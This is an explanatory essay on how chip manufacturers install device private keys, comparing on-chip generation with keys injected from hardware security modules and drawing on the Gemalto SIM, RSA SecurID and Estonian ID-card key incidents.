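# On-chip key generation and externally injected device keys in chip manufacturing

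## Device keys, the factory steps that install them, and what counts as seeing a key

A device private key is a secret number inside a chip that the chip can use to prove its identity over a wire or a network. A data center operator can use it to check that a network card, storage drive or accelerator in one of its servers is the part it ordered and runs the correct firmware. Each chip needs its own key, so the key cannot be part of the circuit design, and the factory has to handle each chip individually.

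Manufacturers install device keys in two main ways. With on-chip generation, the chip makes its own secret during factory test, and only the matching public key leaves it. With injection, a machine outside the chip makes the secret and writes it in. Some designs mix the two. Chips from any of these processes can behave identically in use, but they differ in how many people and machines, apart from the chip itself, could have copied the key. A buyer cannot learn that by examining the chip.

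### Keys, certificates and the hardware that holds them

Signing keys come in pairs. The private key signs a message, and the public key, which anyone may have, checks the signature. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules for certificates on the web, define the private key as the one its holder keeps secret. Computing the private key from the public key should be infeasible.

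A device certificate is a document, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that ties a public key to a particular chip from a particular maker. It is needed because the key alone does not show that it belongs to a real chip. To obtain a certificate, the chip or the factory sends the CA a certificate signing request (CSR), which contains the public key. The CA signs the certificate with its own private key, which it keeps in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer for generating, storing and using keys. Anyone who knows the CA's public key can then check the certificate of any chip the CA has certified.

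The chip also contains a true random number generator (TRNG), a circuit that draws random bits from physical noise, and fuses, which are memory that the factory can write once and that keeps its contents without power. Caliptra, an open-source security block that designers build into larger chips, divides its fuses into partitions. According to the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, writing a checksum into a partition locks it against further changes, although some partitions allow a final erasure when the chip is retired.

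Many chips store a unique device secret (UDS) instead of the private key. The UDS is a random value from which a fixed function computes the key pair, at every start if necessary. *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, 2023), a specification from the Open Compute Project (an industry group for data-center hardware), allows either arrangement. The same UDS and function always give the same key pair, so a copy of the UDS is usually as good as a copy of the key. Some designs mix in another value, such as a hash of the chip's first firmware, but a firmware hash is not normally secret.

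### What a copied key allows

Palmer describes how a server checks its components. The server collects a component's certificates and follows the signatures up to the root key of the provisioner, the party that gave the chip its secret, identity and certificate. It then sends a challenge, and the component must sign its response with its private key. An impostor with only a copy of a good chip's certificate can't produce that signature.

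An impostor with a copy of a device's private key passes the authentication check, because the check tests only whether the responder has the key, not whether it is the original chip. A laptop in another country can use the copy to produce signatures that verify just as well as the chip's own. The chip keeps working as before, so its owner sees no sign of the copy unless somebody happens to compare records and finds the same identity in two places.

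The impostor mainly gains the ability to misrepresent a machine. Chips use their keys for attestation, which means signing reports on their identity and firmware. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a general design for such reports from the internet standards body IETF, warns that attackers who compromise the key material can forge them. A server with altered firmware could then report the approved version, or an ordinary computer could pass as a certified accelerator.

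Palmer gives each chip an identity key pair and an attestation key pair. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which signs the reports. This doesn't help if the identity key leaks, because the thief can create a new attestation key and certify it with the stolen identity key. Such a leak is also awkward to repair. The owner may renew the attestation key, but the specification advises against changing the UDS or the identity key in the field and leaves any such change to the provisioner. The CA can revoke the certificate, but the genuine chip then loses its certification along with the copy.

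A leaked device key compromises only one chip. Richardson (2026) points out in *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* that a thief with the CA's private key could create new identities and impersonate any device. Even a well-guarded CA could certify a public key that no genuine chip holds. Neither abuse requires seeing a device private key, so a design can keep every device key secret and still be vulnerable to both.

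### From the design office to the buyer

The company that designs a chip often does not make it. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes a "fabless" strategy, in which suppliers handle all phases of manufacturing: wafer fabrication, assembly, testing and packaging. NVIDIA therefore does not own the facilities where most of the work on its accelerators takes place.

The designer decides which circuits can write, read and use the fuses, and fixes some values that every copy of the chip will share. OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, has an unusually detailed public account of its factory procedure. According to OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, the designer places public keys in the chip's read-only memory, and the chip uses them to check the signature on any provisioning software. Another shared value is the code that wakes a new chip for its first test.

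The design then goes to a foundry, such as TSMC or Samsung in NVIDIA's case, which builds the circuits on wafers. At this point the chips have no identity. The Caliptra sequence starts from a chip whose fuses are all at zero.

The next step is wafer test, in which a tester, the automated equipment that powers, tests and programs chips, makes contact with each chip while it is still part of the wafer. In the OpenTitan flow, the tester sends the wake-up code, calibrates the analog circuits, runs functional tests and writes a device identifier into the fuses. It can also write codes for unlocking the chip later, then lock the chip for shipment to the next site. These codes enter each chip in clear text, so the wafer-test equipment could record them. This exposure is less serious because the chip holds no device key yet.

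The wafers go to a test house, a contractor that packages and tests chips (also called an OSAT, for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test). The test house unlocks each packaged chip and tests it again, and in both open-source flows the chip can receive its identity during this final test. A chip under test has open debug ports, through which a tester could read a secret from memory. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* therefore specifies hardware that blocks the writing of root secrets during the test states. The chip must first move to a later state, normally a production state with debugging off, and it cannot go back because the fuses record each move.

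Faulty chips are a partial exception, because the designer can reopen debugging on a returned chip with a code unique to that chip. But the hardware mixes the chip's current state into its key computation, so a chip in the repair state cannot produce its old keys.

Caliptra's order differs somewhat. As the CHIPS Alliance describes it, the tester

1. unlocks the raw chip, tests it, and writes the codes for later transitions;
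2. moves the chip into a manufacturing state and writes the remaining fuses, including the UDS;
3. asks the chip for a CSR, with an authentication code attached;
4. forwards both to an HSM, which checks the code and signs the certificate;
5. writes the certificate into storage, if the product has room for it, and moves the chip into production.

The provisioner and the CA work inside someone else's factory, where OpenTitan gives them a provisioning appliance, which is a server with an HSM attached. The tester reaches the appliance over the local network. A cloud service supplies what the appliance needs to sign certificates, and the appliance sends finished certificates to a registry from which buyers can import them. The chip and the appliance are the only things on the factory floor that OpenTitan trusts with secrets. It does not trust the foundry or the test house to keep a device secret,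 but it does assume that the two will not conspire.

The provisioner and the CA operator may be the same company or two different ones. Silicon Labs' *Manufacturing a Product* describes a flow for devices on Amazon's Sidewalk network in which the device generates its key pair during manufacture and an HSM provisioned by Amazon signs the CSR. The HSM's signature determines which public keys count as genuine, and the HSM does not need to handle the device's private key.

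After final test, contract manufacturers build the packaged chips into boards and servers. NVIDIA names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet as companies that assemble, test and package its final products, which it sells to customers including cloud providers, equipment makers, system integrators and distributors. In its account of manufacturing, NVIDIA does not say who installs device keys. Some products receive their identity only at this stage. Richardson describes a factory that presses a finished board onto a "bed of nails", a set of test contacts, and loads the first firmware and keys through them, by which time the board may have crossed a border since its assembly.

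### Three ways to give a chip its identity

Richardson wrote the taxonomy for the Internet Research Task Force, the research counterpart of the IETF, and the August 2026 draft was still in review in September 2026. Richardson divides the ways of making a manufacturer-installed identity into three types, gives them vegetable names to make them easier to remember, and declines to rank them.

In the "avocado" method, the device generates its private key in a protected area and stores it permanently. It sends out a certificate signing request (CSR) and receives a certificate, but the private key never leaves the device. However, the manufacturer has to rely on the device's own random numbers, which may be hard to verify. The assembly line may also have to wait for the certificate authority (CA), because certification cannot start until the device has made its key.

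In the "broccoli" method, the factory generates the key pair outside the device and writes the private key and certificate into it along with the firmware. The factory can prepare keys and certificates ahead of time and take more care over randomness. The major downside, in Richardson's words, is that the key "could be seen by the manufacturing infrastructure". Staff could take it, or an intruder could take it from the equipment, which makes the factory a more valuable target.

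In the "carrot" method, a chip supplier puts a random seed, typically of at least 256 bits, into each chip and sends the same seeds over a secure channel to the company that builds the finished device. The device feeds its seed into a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that always produces the same sequence from the same seed, and makes a key pair from the output. The company does the same on a separate system and gets the same pair. It then certifies the public key and destroys its copy of the private key. The device needs no random source of its own, and the factory that assembles it never has to handle the key, but the company has the private key until it destroys its copy. Richardson regards the transfer of the seeds, often by courier and in batches, as the weakest part of the method.

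(There are two further variants, "squash" and "spinach", for products that contain a secure element, a separate chip designed to keep keys from coming out. In "squash" the device generates its key pair with the help of the secure element. In "spinach" the supplier of the secure element generates the key pair in its own factory, before the device manufacturer receives the part.)

Palmer classifies the methods differently. A provisioner that follows the Open Compute specification must report one of three methods: the chip generates both its UDS and its identity key; the provisioner injects the UDS and the chip derives the key from it; or the provisioner injects both. In the second method, the chip computes its own private key, which never leaves the chip, so a supplier could truthfully advertise the key as "generated on the chip". But the provisioner made the UDS and can run the same function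 to get the same key. In one of the specification's protocol diagrams, the provisioner does this so that the production line doesn't need a CA. For secrecy, on-chip generation therefore has to mean that the chip generates the secret from which the key is derived, not only the key.

### What it means to have a key

The designs differ in which parties, other than the chip itself, have ever held a given chip's private key in readable form or held enough information to compute it. A party here is an organization, including its staff and equipment. An intruder in the organization's network gets whatever the organization has.

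The CA/Browser Forum's rules for web certificates treat a private key as compromised if its value has reached an unauthorized person, or if such a person "has had access to it". Access is enough, without proof that a copy exists, and that principle applies well to chips. But the rules count only unauthorized people, and a provisioner that injects keys is authorized to handle them even though it can sign as any of those chips. A test for chips therefore has to count authorized parties too, without implying that they have done anything wrong. The IETF's *PKIX Evidence for Remote Attestation* (2025) is stricter. It defines an attestation key as one under the sole control of the device that attests, which excludes any key with a second copy in a provisioner's database.

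A party can come to have a key in five ways.

1. It keeps a copy. A provisioner that generates keys in an HSM and files them in a database has all of them for as long as the database, or any backup of it, exists.
2. The key passes through its equipment. A tester that writes an unencrypted key into a chip may hold it only for a moment, but whoever controls the tester's software could make it record what it writes.
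3. It can recompute the key from a seed. The party may have no private key on file anywhere. A stored UDS or seed and knowledge of the function will do.
4. It can predict the key, because the random number generator that produced it is weak or because someone has rigged it. This party may never have been near the factory.
5. It can read the key out of the chip, through a debug port that someone has left open or by physical attack.

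These are worth distinguishing because fixing one often doesn't fix the others. For example, deleting a database of keys achieves little if the seeds remain, and encrypting the line between the HSM and the chip has no effect on a copy in the HSM.

Physical attack on a finished chip threatens every design. The IETF architecture lists the methods that a highly protected chip must withstand: opening the package to reach the silicon, disturbing the power supply or the clock, injecting faults, and measuring radio emissions or power consumption while the chip computes. A chip that signs must contain its private key, or the secret the key is derived from, so generating the key on-chip gives no protection against a laboratory that has the chip. A physical attack requires the chip itself and normally yields only that chip's key, whereas a hidden log on a tester could collect the key of every chip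 on the line.

### Three hard cases

Suppose first that the tester relays the key only in encrypted form. Richardson notes that the usual obstacle is that a blank device has no key with which to decrypt anything. OpenTitan's injection procedure solves this by having the chip generate a temporary key pair. The chip sends out the temporary public key and its identifier, with an authentication tag that only the chip and the provisioning appliance can compute. The tester passes this message to the appliance, which checks the tag, generates the device secrets, encrypts them so that only the temporary private key can decrypt them, and returns the result. The tester forwards the encrypted secrets to the chip but cannot read them, so the test house does not have the key, although the appliance does.

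That verdict depends heavily on the tag. If the tester could forge one, it could send the appliance its own temporary public key, decrypt the reply, and obtain a device secret with a matching valid certificate. OpenTitan does not publish how the chip and the appliance come to share the key behind the tag, so its assumption that the foundry will not help the test house matters here. The IETF architecture describes the general problem as recursive, because the keys that protect provisioning must have arrived securely beforehand, and so must the keys that protected those. The verdict also depends on the chip's random numbers. If the temporary private keys were guessable, a test house that had stored the encrypted blocks could decrypt them later. Injection in this form therefore still relies partly on the chip's own generator, which its users may have hoped to avoid.

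If an HSM deletes its copy of a device key, the provisioner had the key but, provided the deletion was complete, no longer has it. Richardson judges that when a plant generates a key, installs it immediately and never stores it, the window for an attacker shrinks immensely, although the plant loses much of the convenience of working ahead. A backup from before the deletion would still hold the key, and if the HSM derived its keys from a seed that survives, someone could derive the key again. An auditor can inspect how the HSM is set up, but no inspection of the chip can show that no copy exists elsewhere. The provisioner therefore had the key until a stated time, and any assurance that no copy remained after that depends on its procedures and on whoever checked them.

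A factory that could have logged a key has to count among the parties that have had it, even if it says it did not log it. This does not accuse the factory of lying, but outsiders cannot tell a true denial from a false one, and the factory may itself be honestly mistaken, since an intruder in its network would be unlikely to report the theft. Palmer recommends protecting key material on the assumption that manufacturing networks are fully compromised, and under that assumption the factory's good faith is irrelevant. It would also be wrong to record that the factory kept the key, because the evidence supports only access, not copying. The records in the Open Compute specification would not show whether the key was copied. They provide for an audit of how many certificates the CA's key has signed, but the corresponding entry for the UDS and the device identity private key is "no".

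## Keys generated in a hardware security module and written into the chip

With injection, a chip gets its identity much as it gets its firmware. The provisioner prepares the data elsewhere, and a tester loads it. Factories differ in the details, but the usual order is as follows.

1. The HSM makes the key pair. It draws random bits and turns them into a private key. For an elliptic-curve key, this is a whole number *d* between 1 and *n* − 1, where *n* is a fixed property of the curve. The public key is the point *dG*, the result of adding a fixed point *G* to itself *d* times. If the chip is to store a UDS instead, the HSM draws the UDS and computes the key pair from it.
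2. The CA certifies the public key. As Richardson describes it, the factory keeps the private key in a restricted area, uses it to form a CSR, and gets back a certificate, often with other data such as a serial number. The chip plays no part in this, so the factory can do it for thousands of keys in one session.
3. The secret travels to the test floor, either as a file or over a network from an HSM in the same building.
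4. The tester assigns an unused key to the chip in its socket. It writes the key into the fuses itself or passes it to a program on the chip that does the writing. In the OpenTitan flow, such a program receives the secrets and the certificate in pieces of 1 KB and installs the secrets in fuses and flash memory.
5. The chip locks the fuses. Under the Open Compute specification that Palmer edited, nothing may write the UDS or the identity key after provisioning, and only the chip's own key-generation and signing functions may read them. OpenTitan also has the chip compute its public key and compare it with the certificate, which catches a bad write before the chip ships.
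6. The provisioner deletes its copy of the secret or archives it.

The factory also has to track which keys it has used and which chips have failed. If a tester uses the same key twice, two chips share an identity. If a chip fails a test after receiving its key, the key and certificate remain valid even though the chip doesn't work. Palmer includes audits of produced and scrapped parts among the supply chain safeguards.

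### Getting the key across the test floor

The transfer from the HSM to the chip is the hardest part to protect. Several standard protocols for obtaining certificates allow a server to generate a key pair for a device, and all of them strongly recommend encrypting the private key in transit. This is often impossible with a blank chip because it has no key of its own. Richardson considers an unencrypted transfer acceptable if the device is on a direct wired network with addresses that outsiders cannot reach, since such a network can often be as secure as a set of test contacts.

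That is probably right, but test contacts are a weak requirement, because a key sent through them unencrypted also passes through the tester unencrypted. Palmer more strictly requires the facility to guarantee a secure channel between the provisioner and the chip. A private cable keeps out attackers on the internet but doesn't protect the key from an intruder who is already in the tester.

Designers have three main remedies, which they can combine.

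One way to protect keys on their way to the chip is to build a decryption key into the circuit design, so that every chip has it from the start. NVIDIA does this for Jetson, its line of small computers for robots and other machines. According to NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key and Expansion Key Provisioning*, the company that builds the finished product holds the same key, called a transport key, in its hardware security module. The company encrypts the data to be written into the chip's fuses, and the chip decrypts it. NVIDIA says it does this because the factory floor might not be very secure. For DRIVE, its computers for cars, NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key Provisioning* describes keeping the readable fuse data in a secure facility and sending only an encrypted and signed file to the factory. An earlier edition of the Jetson guide describes an array of 64 such transport keys.

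AMD has a similar scheme for the keys with which customers encrypt their boot software. These keys pose the same transport problem as identity keys. AMD's *Gray/Obfuscated Keys* (2024) describes the transport key as a "family key" in the metal layers of the chip, identical in every Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC. A customer encrypts its own key with the family key. It can then send the result to a contract manufacturer without disclosing the original key, according to AMD's *BIF File for Obfuscated Form Gray Key Stored in eFUSE* (2023).

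The weakness is that a whole family of chips shares the transport key, and both the designer and any customer that encrypts with it have a copy. AMD's *Spartan UltraScale+ Grey Key Generation* explains that AMD gives the family key for another line of chips to customers who request access. The foundry could in principle read the transport key from the layout, since it makes the metal layers. Any party with the transport key can decrypt a key file it obtains. A laboratory that extracts the key from one chip therefore exposes every recorded file that relied on it.

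Public-key encryption removes part of this exposure. Microchip's *Generating the Customer Key Payload*, written for its SAM9X7 processors, describes how customers encrypt their keys with a public key that belongs to the chip's built-in boot code. The customer's HSM then needs no secret transport key, so breaking into it doesn't let a thief read other customers' files. But the chip must still contain the matching private key, and whoever put it there may have a copy.

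The processor designer Arm offers both a built-in key and an alternative in its security subsystem. In a May 2025 mailing-list exchange with Takekazu Tabata, an architect at Fujitsu, the Arm engineer Raef Coles set out how the built-in version works. The chip starts from a key in the circuit design and derives the transport key in two steps:

*K*₁ = derive(*K*, "KMASTER_DM")
*K*₂ = derive(*K*₁, "KPROV_DM")

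Here *K* is the built-in key, and *K*₂ protects the secrets of the device maker, the company that builds a product around the chip. The labels are public, so anyone who has *K* can compute *K*₂. Coles says that the chip maker has *K* and could use it to snoop on the device maker's secrets.

It is also worth checking that the encryption is switched on. Trusted Firmware-M's *RSE provisioning*, the manual for this subsystem's open-source firmware, warned that the files with "encrypted" in their names were not encrypted, because a software library lacked the necessary function. Coles told Tabata that the manual describes an older method and that the developers have since overhauled the code.

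Alternatively, the chip and the HSM can agree on a session key for a single transfer, which leaves no shared transport key to steal. The chip draws a random number *a* and sends *aG*, and the HSM draws *b* and sends *bG*. Both can then compute *abG*, but the tester that relays the messages cannot. In OpenTitan's procedure, the authentication tag stops the tester from replacing *aG* with its own value. The chip also checks the appliance's public key against a list in its signed provisioning software, which stops the tester from planting a secret it already has.

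Coles describes a session key for a chip that already has an attestation key from the chip maker and uses it to authenticate itself to the device maker. Coles considers the session key more secure than the built-in key because the chip maker can't compute it. But this method works for every secret except the first, because the chip has no earlier key to authenticate itself with when the chip maker installs its original identity.

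The last remedy is to put the HSM beside the tester, so that key files don't have to cross the internet or be stored on a disk in an office. The tester is still between the HSM and the chip, so moving the HSM closer does not hide the key from the tester. OpenTitan uses a session key in addition to placing the HSM there. This placement also increases exposure, because a machine that creates device secrets and can sign certificates is now in a contractor's building.

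### What injection saves

Palmer reports that provisioners often prefer to generate secrets elsewhere and "squirt" them into the chip. The first reason given is that an external machine produces keys and random bits much faster than a chip can. This saves much more time for RSA keys than for elliptic-curve keys. Generating an RSA key requires a search for two large primes, which takes an unpredictable time on a small processor, while an elliptic-curve key requires one random number and one multiplication.

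With injection, the production line doesn't have to wait for the certificate authority (CA) to issue a certificate. Richardson notes that the connection to the CA can then be less reliable without shutting down production. NVIDIA uses certificates made in advance for a security module that runs as software on Jetson computers. According to NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM*, the manufacturer generates the certificates and packs them into an encrypted file that it loads during production.

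Advance preparation also lets the CA keep its signing key offline. Richardson calls this the strongest protection for a CA key, but says that a signature may then take days, or even weeks to months if several people have to open a locked facility. No test line can wait that long for each chip. A provisioner that injects keys could have the CA sign 100,000 certificates in one sitting and then lock its key away again. Since a stolen CA key endangers every device and a stolen device key only one, a provisioner could reasonably accept some risk to device keys to keep the CA key offline. In practice this argument is weaker, because many CAs already compromise by keeping the root key offline and signing with a subordinate key that is available at any time.

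The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the time at stake. Suppose that the ordinary tests take 20 seconds per chip, writing and locking the fuses takes 1 second, and making a key pair on the chip takes 1 second. A remote CA replies in 3 seconds, and an HSM beside the tester replies in half a second.

| Design | Tests | Key pair on chip | Wait for reply | Write and lock | Total | Chips per hour |
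|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, keys and certificates prepared ahead | 20 s | – | – | 1 s | 21 s | 171 |
| Injection with a session key, HSM beside the tester | 20 s | 1 s | 0.5 s | 1 s | 22.5 s | 160 |
| On-chip generation, certificate from an HSM beside the tester | 20 s | 1 s | 0.5 s | 1 s | 22.5 s | 160 |
| On-chip generation, certificate from a remote CA | 20 s | 1 s | 3 s | 1 s | 25 s | 144 |

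The slowest design takes 4 seconds longer per chip than the fastest, so the same tester handles 16% fewer chips per hour. Over a million chips, this adds about 1,100 hours of tester time. If an hour costs $100, that is 11 cents per chip, or less than 1.5 cents if the tester handles eight chips at once and they all wait together. Manufacturers care about such amounts. Coles reports that Arm's partners objected to the time a chip needs to check a signature during provisioning, because it raises test costs. An extra 11 cents is significant for a part that sells for a dollar but negligible for a server processor.

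An outage can reduce output more than the delay does. If the remote CA is unreachable for an hour, each tester in the slowest design falls 144 chips behind, while a line with prepared certificates keeps running. A factory that generates keys on-chip can also avoid this by storing the CSRs and having them signed later, as long as the product can leave the line without its certificate in memory.

The two middle rows show the same time, only partly because of the numbers chosen. In OpenTitan's protected form of injection, the chip has to make a temporary key pair and exchange messages with the HSM, which is about as much work as making its permanent key and requesting a certificate. OpenTitan supports both designs with the same appliance, which can sign certificates locally for either. So a provisioner that protects keys in transit may lose most of the speed that made injection attractive, unless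 it accepts the exposure that comes with a built-in transport key.

The remaining argument concerns randomness. Palmer notes that external processes can run more extensive entropy tests, including tests that a single device might pass but many devices would fail collectively. Suppose that a faulty generator can produce only about a million different keys (2²⁰, to be exact). Each key looks perfectly random, and no chip can detect the fault by examining its own output. But among 10,000 chips one would expect

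10,000² / (2 × 2²⁰) ≈ 48

pairs with identical keys. Somebody who sees all the keys together would notice at once.

This is a good reason to test keys in bulk, but bulk testing doesn't always require generating them outside the chip. Identical private keys have identical public keys, so a factory with on-chip generation could find the 48 pairs by comparing the public keys the chips export. Outside generation helps more when the fault is subtler than repeated keys, because the provisioner can examine a long run of raw random bits from one well-understood source and replace the source if it fails. However, an undetected fault in that source affects every chip on the line.

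Palmer weighs throughput, secrecy and assurance of randomness and still recommends that each device generate its own UDS and identity key, because injection exposes both to attacks that on-chip generation avoids or greatly reduces. Injection seems to add little for an expensive chip with a well-tested random number generator and an HSM near the tester. It is easier to justify for a cheap chip that has a poor generator and is made far from the CA.

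### Two Microchip pages that seem to disagree

It can be hard to find out which design a manufacturer uses. Microchip sells secure elements with keys and certificates already installed, and its documentation has two pages titled *Private Keys* with nearly the same opening. According to one, the private keys are generated "by the HSM at provision time", but according to the other, they come from the secure element's own TRNG.

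The two data sheets describe different products in the ATECC608 family. The HSM appears in the data sheet for the ECC608-TFLXWPC, which Microchip configured for Qi wireless chargers. These chargers must authenticate themselves before they may deliver more than 5 watts. The TRNG appears in the data sheet for the ATECC608B-TFLXTLS, which Microchip aims at common uses in internet-connected devices. The data sheets don't strictly contradict each other, since Microchip could inject keys into one part and let the other generate its own.

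Other Microchip documents make a real difference look less likely. Microchip's *Cryptographic Operation* says the ATECC608B can generate private keys internally so that nobody outside ever knows them. Microchip's *ECC608-TFLXWPC CryptoAuthentication Data Sheet* lists the command for this in the charger part too. The corresponding *Cryptographic Operation* page for the TA010-TFLXWPC, a different chip for Qi chargers, also says that keys are generated inside the device. Microchip's brochure for the whole range says the credentials are generated "inside each secure element's boundary" with the help of HSMs in the company's factories.

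The brochure suggests that the HSM runs the procedure and signs the certificate but the chip generates the key, which would reconcile the two pages and make "by the HSM" loose wording. This seems the likelier explanation, but it is not certain, because the chip may support a command that the factory didn't use. If the charger page is literally correct, Microchip's HSMs have had the private key of every such chip. Both pages also say that the keys "can never be read". That holds for either design, because it refers to reading a key out of the chip, not to a copy that was in the HSM beforehand. A buyer who needs to know which design was used would have to ask Microchip.

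### Who has the key afterwards

A provisioner can delete each key as soon as the chip has it, keep a batch until the last chip has passed its tests, or archive the keys permanently. Storing a batch allows keys to be prepared in advance and lets the tester retry a failed write, but one break-in can then expose many keys. If a provisioner stores 50,000 keys and deletes each one after use, an intruder who copies the file at a random moment gets 25,000 on average. If the provisioner deletes them only at the end of the batch, the intruder gets all 50,000. If the HSM makes each key on demand and deletes it after the write, an intruder who copies the stored keys once gets at most one, although an intruder who stays in the system can still collect them all.

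Some industry rules limit how long a key's generator may keep a copy. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *PKI Certificate Policy* (2024) covers devices that follow Matter, a standard for smart-home products. A certificate authority (CA) that generates keys for a requestor, the party that applies for the certificates, must encrypt them for delivery and may keep no copy for more than two weeks after delivery to the requestor, which may be well before a device receives its key. The policy forbids anyone to archive a requestor's signing keys or deposit them with a third party. It allows backups of device keys under the control of the requestor or another authorized administrator, as long as they are not in readable form, and the two-week limit does not apply to these backups. A device can therefore comply with the policy while a copy of its key still exists elsewhere.

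The table shows which parties have the private key under each practice.

| Party | Deleted at once | Stored for a batch | Archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisioner, which runs the HSM | Has each key until the chip has received it | Has the whole batch until it deletes the file and any backups | Has every key for as long as the archive or a backup exists |
| Test house, if keys pass through the tester in the clear | Has each key as it passes | Has each key as it passes, and the whole batch if a readable file is on its machines | Has each key as it passes, but not the archive if that is elsewhere |
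| Test house, if keys pass through encrypted | Does not have the key | Has at most an encrypted file | Has at most an encrypted file |
| Designer, foundry or customer with a built-in transport key | Can read any transfer that it manages to record | Can also read a stolen batch file in transport form | Can also read archived transfer files, even years later |
| CA | Has only the public key, unless it also runs the HSM | Same | Same |
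| Board maker and buyer | Have only the chip | Same | Same |

One company may fill several of these roles. For Qi chargers, Microchip supplies the pre-provisioned chip and is also a licensed CA, so a buyer cannot assume that the provisioner and the CA are separate companies. The table is also accurate only if every party deletes what it is supposed to delete, and the provisioner can vouch only for its own copy.

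## Leaks and retained copies of injected keys

The best-documented failures of externally made keys come from SIM cards, login tokens, identity cards and phones. SIM cards and login tokens are only partly comparable to devices with private keys, because a second party needs a copy of their secrets. Identity cards and phones are a closer comparison because they contain private signing keys that nobody else needs.

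### SIM card keys

A SIM card contains a secret key, and the mobile operator has a copy. When a phone connects, the network sends a random number, and the card and the operator each put it through the same function along with the key. If the results match, the card is genuine. The same calculation gives both sides a key for encrypting calls. The card's manufacturer usually writes the secret key into the card and sends the operator its copy, so files of keys regularly pass between companies.

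The Intercept reported on February 19, 2015 that American and British spy agencies had hacked Gemalto, the world's largest SIM card manufacturer, in 2010 and 2011 (Mok, *Gemalto hacking shows that NSA and GCHQ are not shy about targeting*, 2015). The story relied on documents from Edward Snowden (DW, *Gemalto admits it NSA/GCHQ hack*, 2015). EFF, an American digital rights group, quoted The Intercept's warning that stolen keys can also decrypt calls that an agency recorded earlier. A stolen device private key is less useful for this, because a signature contains nothing to decrypt.

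Six days after the story appeared, Gemalto (2015) concluded that the operation had probably happened but that the attackers had reached only its office networks. It kept SIM keys on separate networks with no outside connection, and said the attackers had therefore targeted keys in transit to the operators. In the summer of 2010, it had caught someone trying to spy on the office network at a French site. It had also found malicious emails, apparently from Gemalto, sent to an operator. It couldn't identify the attackers at the time.

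The total number of stolen keys is unknown. The leaked documents listed twelve operators, but Gemalto said it had never sold SIM cards to four of them, including a Somali carrier that reportedly lost 300,000 keys. By Gemalto's count, only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges in one table came from SIM suppliers. According to the documents, interception failed against Pakistani networks, and Gemalto confirmed that it was using its secure transfer system with operators there at the time.

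The Pakistani case is good evidence for encrypting keys in transit. Gemalto's assurance about its production network is weaker evidence, because it relies on a short investigation and on the company's own records of attacks it had noticed more than four years earlier.

Gemalto also said that stolen keys would expose only calls on 2G networks, which is doubtful as a general rule. 3G and 4G also derive encryption keys from the card's secret and a random number that the network sends openly, so a thief who had the secret and the operator's algorithm settings could compute those keys. More convincingly, Gemalto pointed out that most 2G cards in the targeted countries were prepaid and lasted only three to six months, after which their keys were of little use for new calls. It announced no recall, but recommended encrypting keys in storage and in transit, using the latest cards, and giving each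 operator its own algorithms.

### SecurID seeds

SecurID tokens, from the security company RSA, are small fobs that display a new six-digit login code about every 60 seconds. Slides from Boston University give the calculation as

code = *H*(seed, time, serial number)

where *H* is a function that is hard to reverse. Ladkin (2021), in *The RSA Hack, Ten Years On*, notes that the system to which the user logs in runs the same algorithm. It therefore needs a copy of every token's seed.

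According to WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*, RSA also kept copies of its seeds, on a single, well-protected server known as the "seed warehouse". In 2011 intruders got into RSA's network with a phishing email. Ladkin writes that a Chinese state actor stole the seeds.

SecurID had more than 40 million users, but RSA did not say publicly at the time exactly what it had lost. The security company Sophos noted that the impact on customers was therefore largely unknown, and that anyone with a token's seed might be able to reproduce its codes. According to Pixel Envy's *Inside the 2011 RSA Breach*, the NSA and Lockheed Martin said that Chinese intelligence used the seeds to get into American defense contractors. RSA accepted at the time that this was possible, but former RSA executives now say there is too little evidence for it. In June 2011 RSA offered many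 customers replacement tokens.

Customers' login systems used the seeds to check codes, a task that did not require RSA to have a copy. RSA's copy was presumably useful for resupplying customers who had lost theirs. Without it, a thief would have had to break into each customer's systems separately to steal the seeds.

### Estonian identity cards

Estonian identity cards have two key pairs, one for logging in to online services and one for legally binding signatures. The state's contract with the manufacturer, again Gemalto, required each card to generate its keys on its own chip. An official at the Interior Ministry's IT center had publicly dismissed fears that the state could have copies of the keys. Kivimägi wrote in *Rebuttal* that nobody loads keys onto the card because "the card generates them itself".

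Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, describes how an analysis of certificates from the public repository contradicted this. Some cards shared a public key, and therefore a private key, with another person's card. Two chips that generate their keys at random have practically no chance of such a match, so something outside the cards must have generated the key and written it into both. The holders of two such cards could impersonate each other.

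Arnis Parsovs, a researcher at the University of Tartu, told Estonia's Information System Authority about the problem in February 2017. According to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*, the authority asked the company Cybernetica to check the finding only after dealing with ROCA, an unrelated flaw that weakened keys on newer cards. Cybernetica then looked for statistical patterns in the public keys, because searching for matching keys finds only those that were used twice.

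An RSA public key can reveal its origin because different programs choose the two secret primes differently. Suppose that one program only ever picks primes of at least 1.5 × 2¹⁰²³. Their product, which is part of the public key, is then at least

(1.5 × 2¹⁰²³)² = 1.125 × 2²⁰⁴⁷

If a key-generation program never produces a 2,048-bit product below a certain limit, a product below that limit cannot have come from that program. This is a simplified example, not Cybernetica's actual test. One key may fit several programs, but a large group of keys can show a pattern that only one of them produces. Cybernetica and the university concluded that 74,581 cards had received keys from outside the chip.

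These cards received the keys when they were renewed, not when they were new. ID.ee's official notice, *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*, limits the problem to older cards renewed at police service points between July 2012 and July 2017. Cards renewed from a home computer were unaffected. Kivimägi's assurance may therefore have been true of new cards. Cybernetica's Arne Ansper thought the keys were probably generated outside the card to save time, because generating an RSA key on the card could take minutes or much longer while people stood in line.

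About 12,500 of the cards were still valid when the authorities announced the problem in May 2018. The police declared their certificates invalid from June 1 and replaced those with more than three months of validity left. ID.ee explains that whoever generated a key could use it without the card or its PIN, because only the chip checks the PIN. The authorities knew of no misuse. Ansper said it was impossible to tell whether anyone had stolen keys, and he wasn't sure that even a very thorough investigation could determine this.

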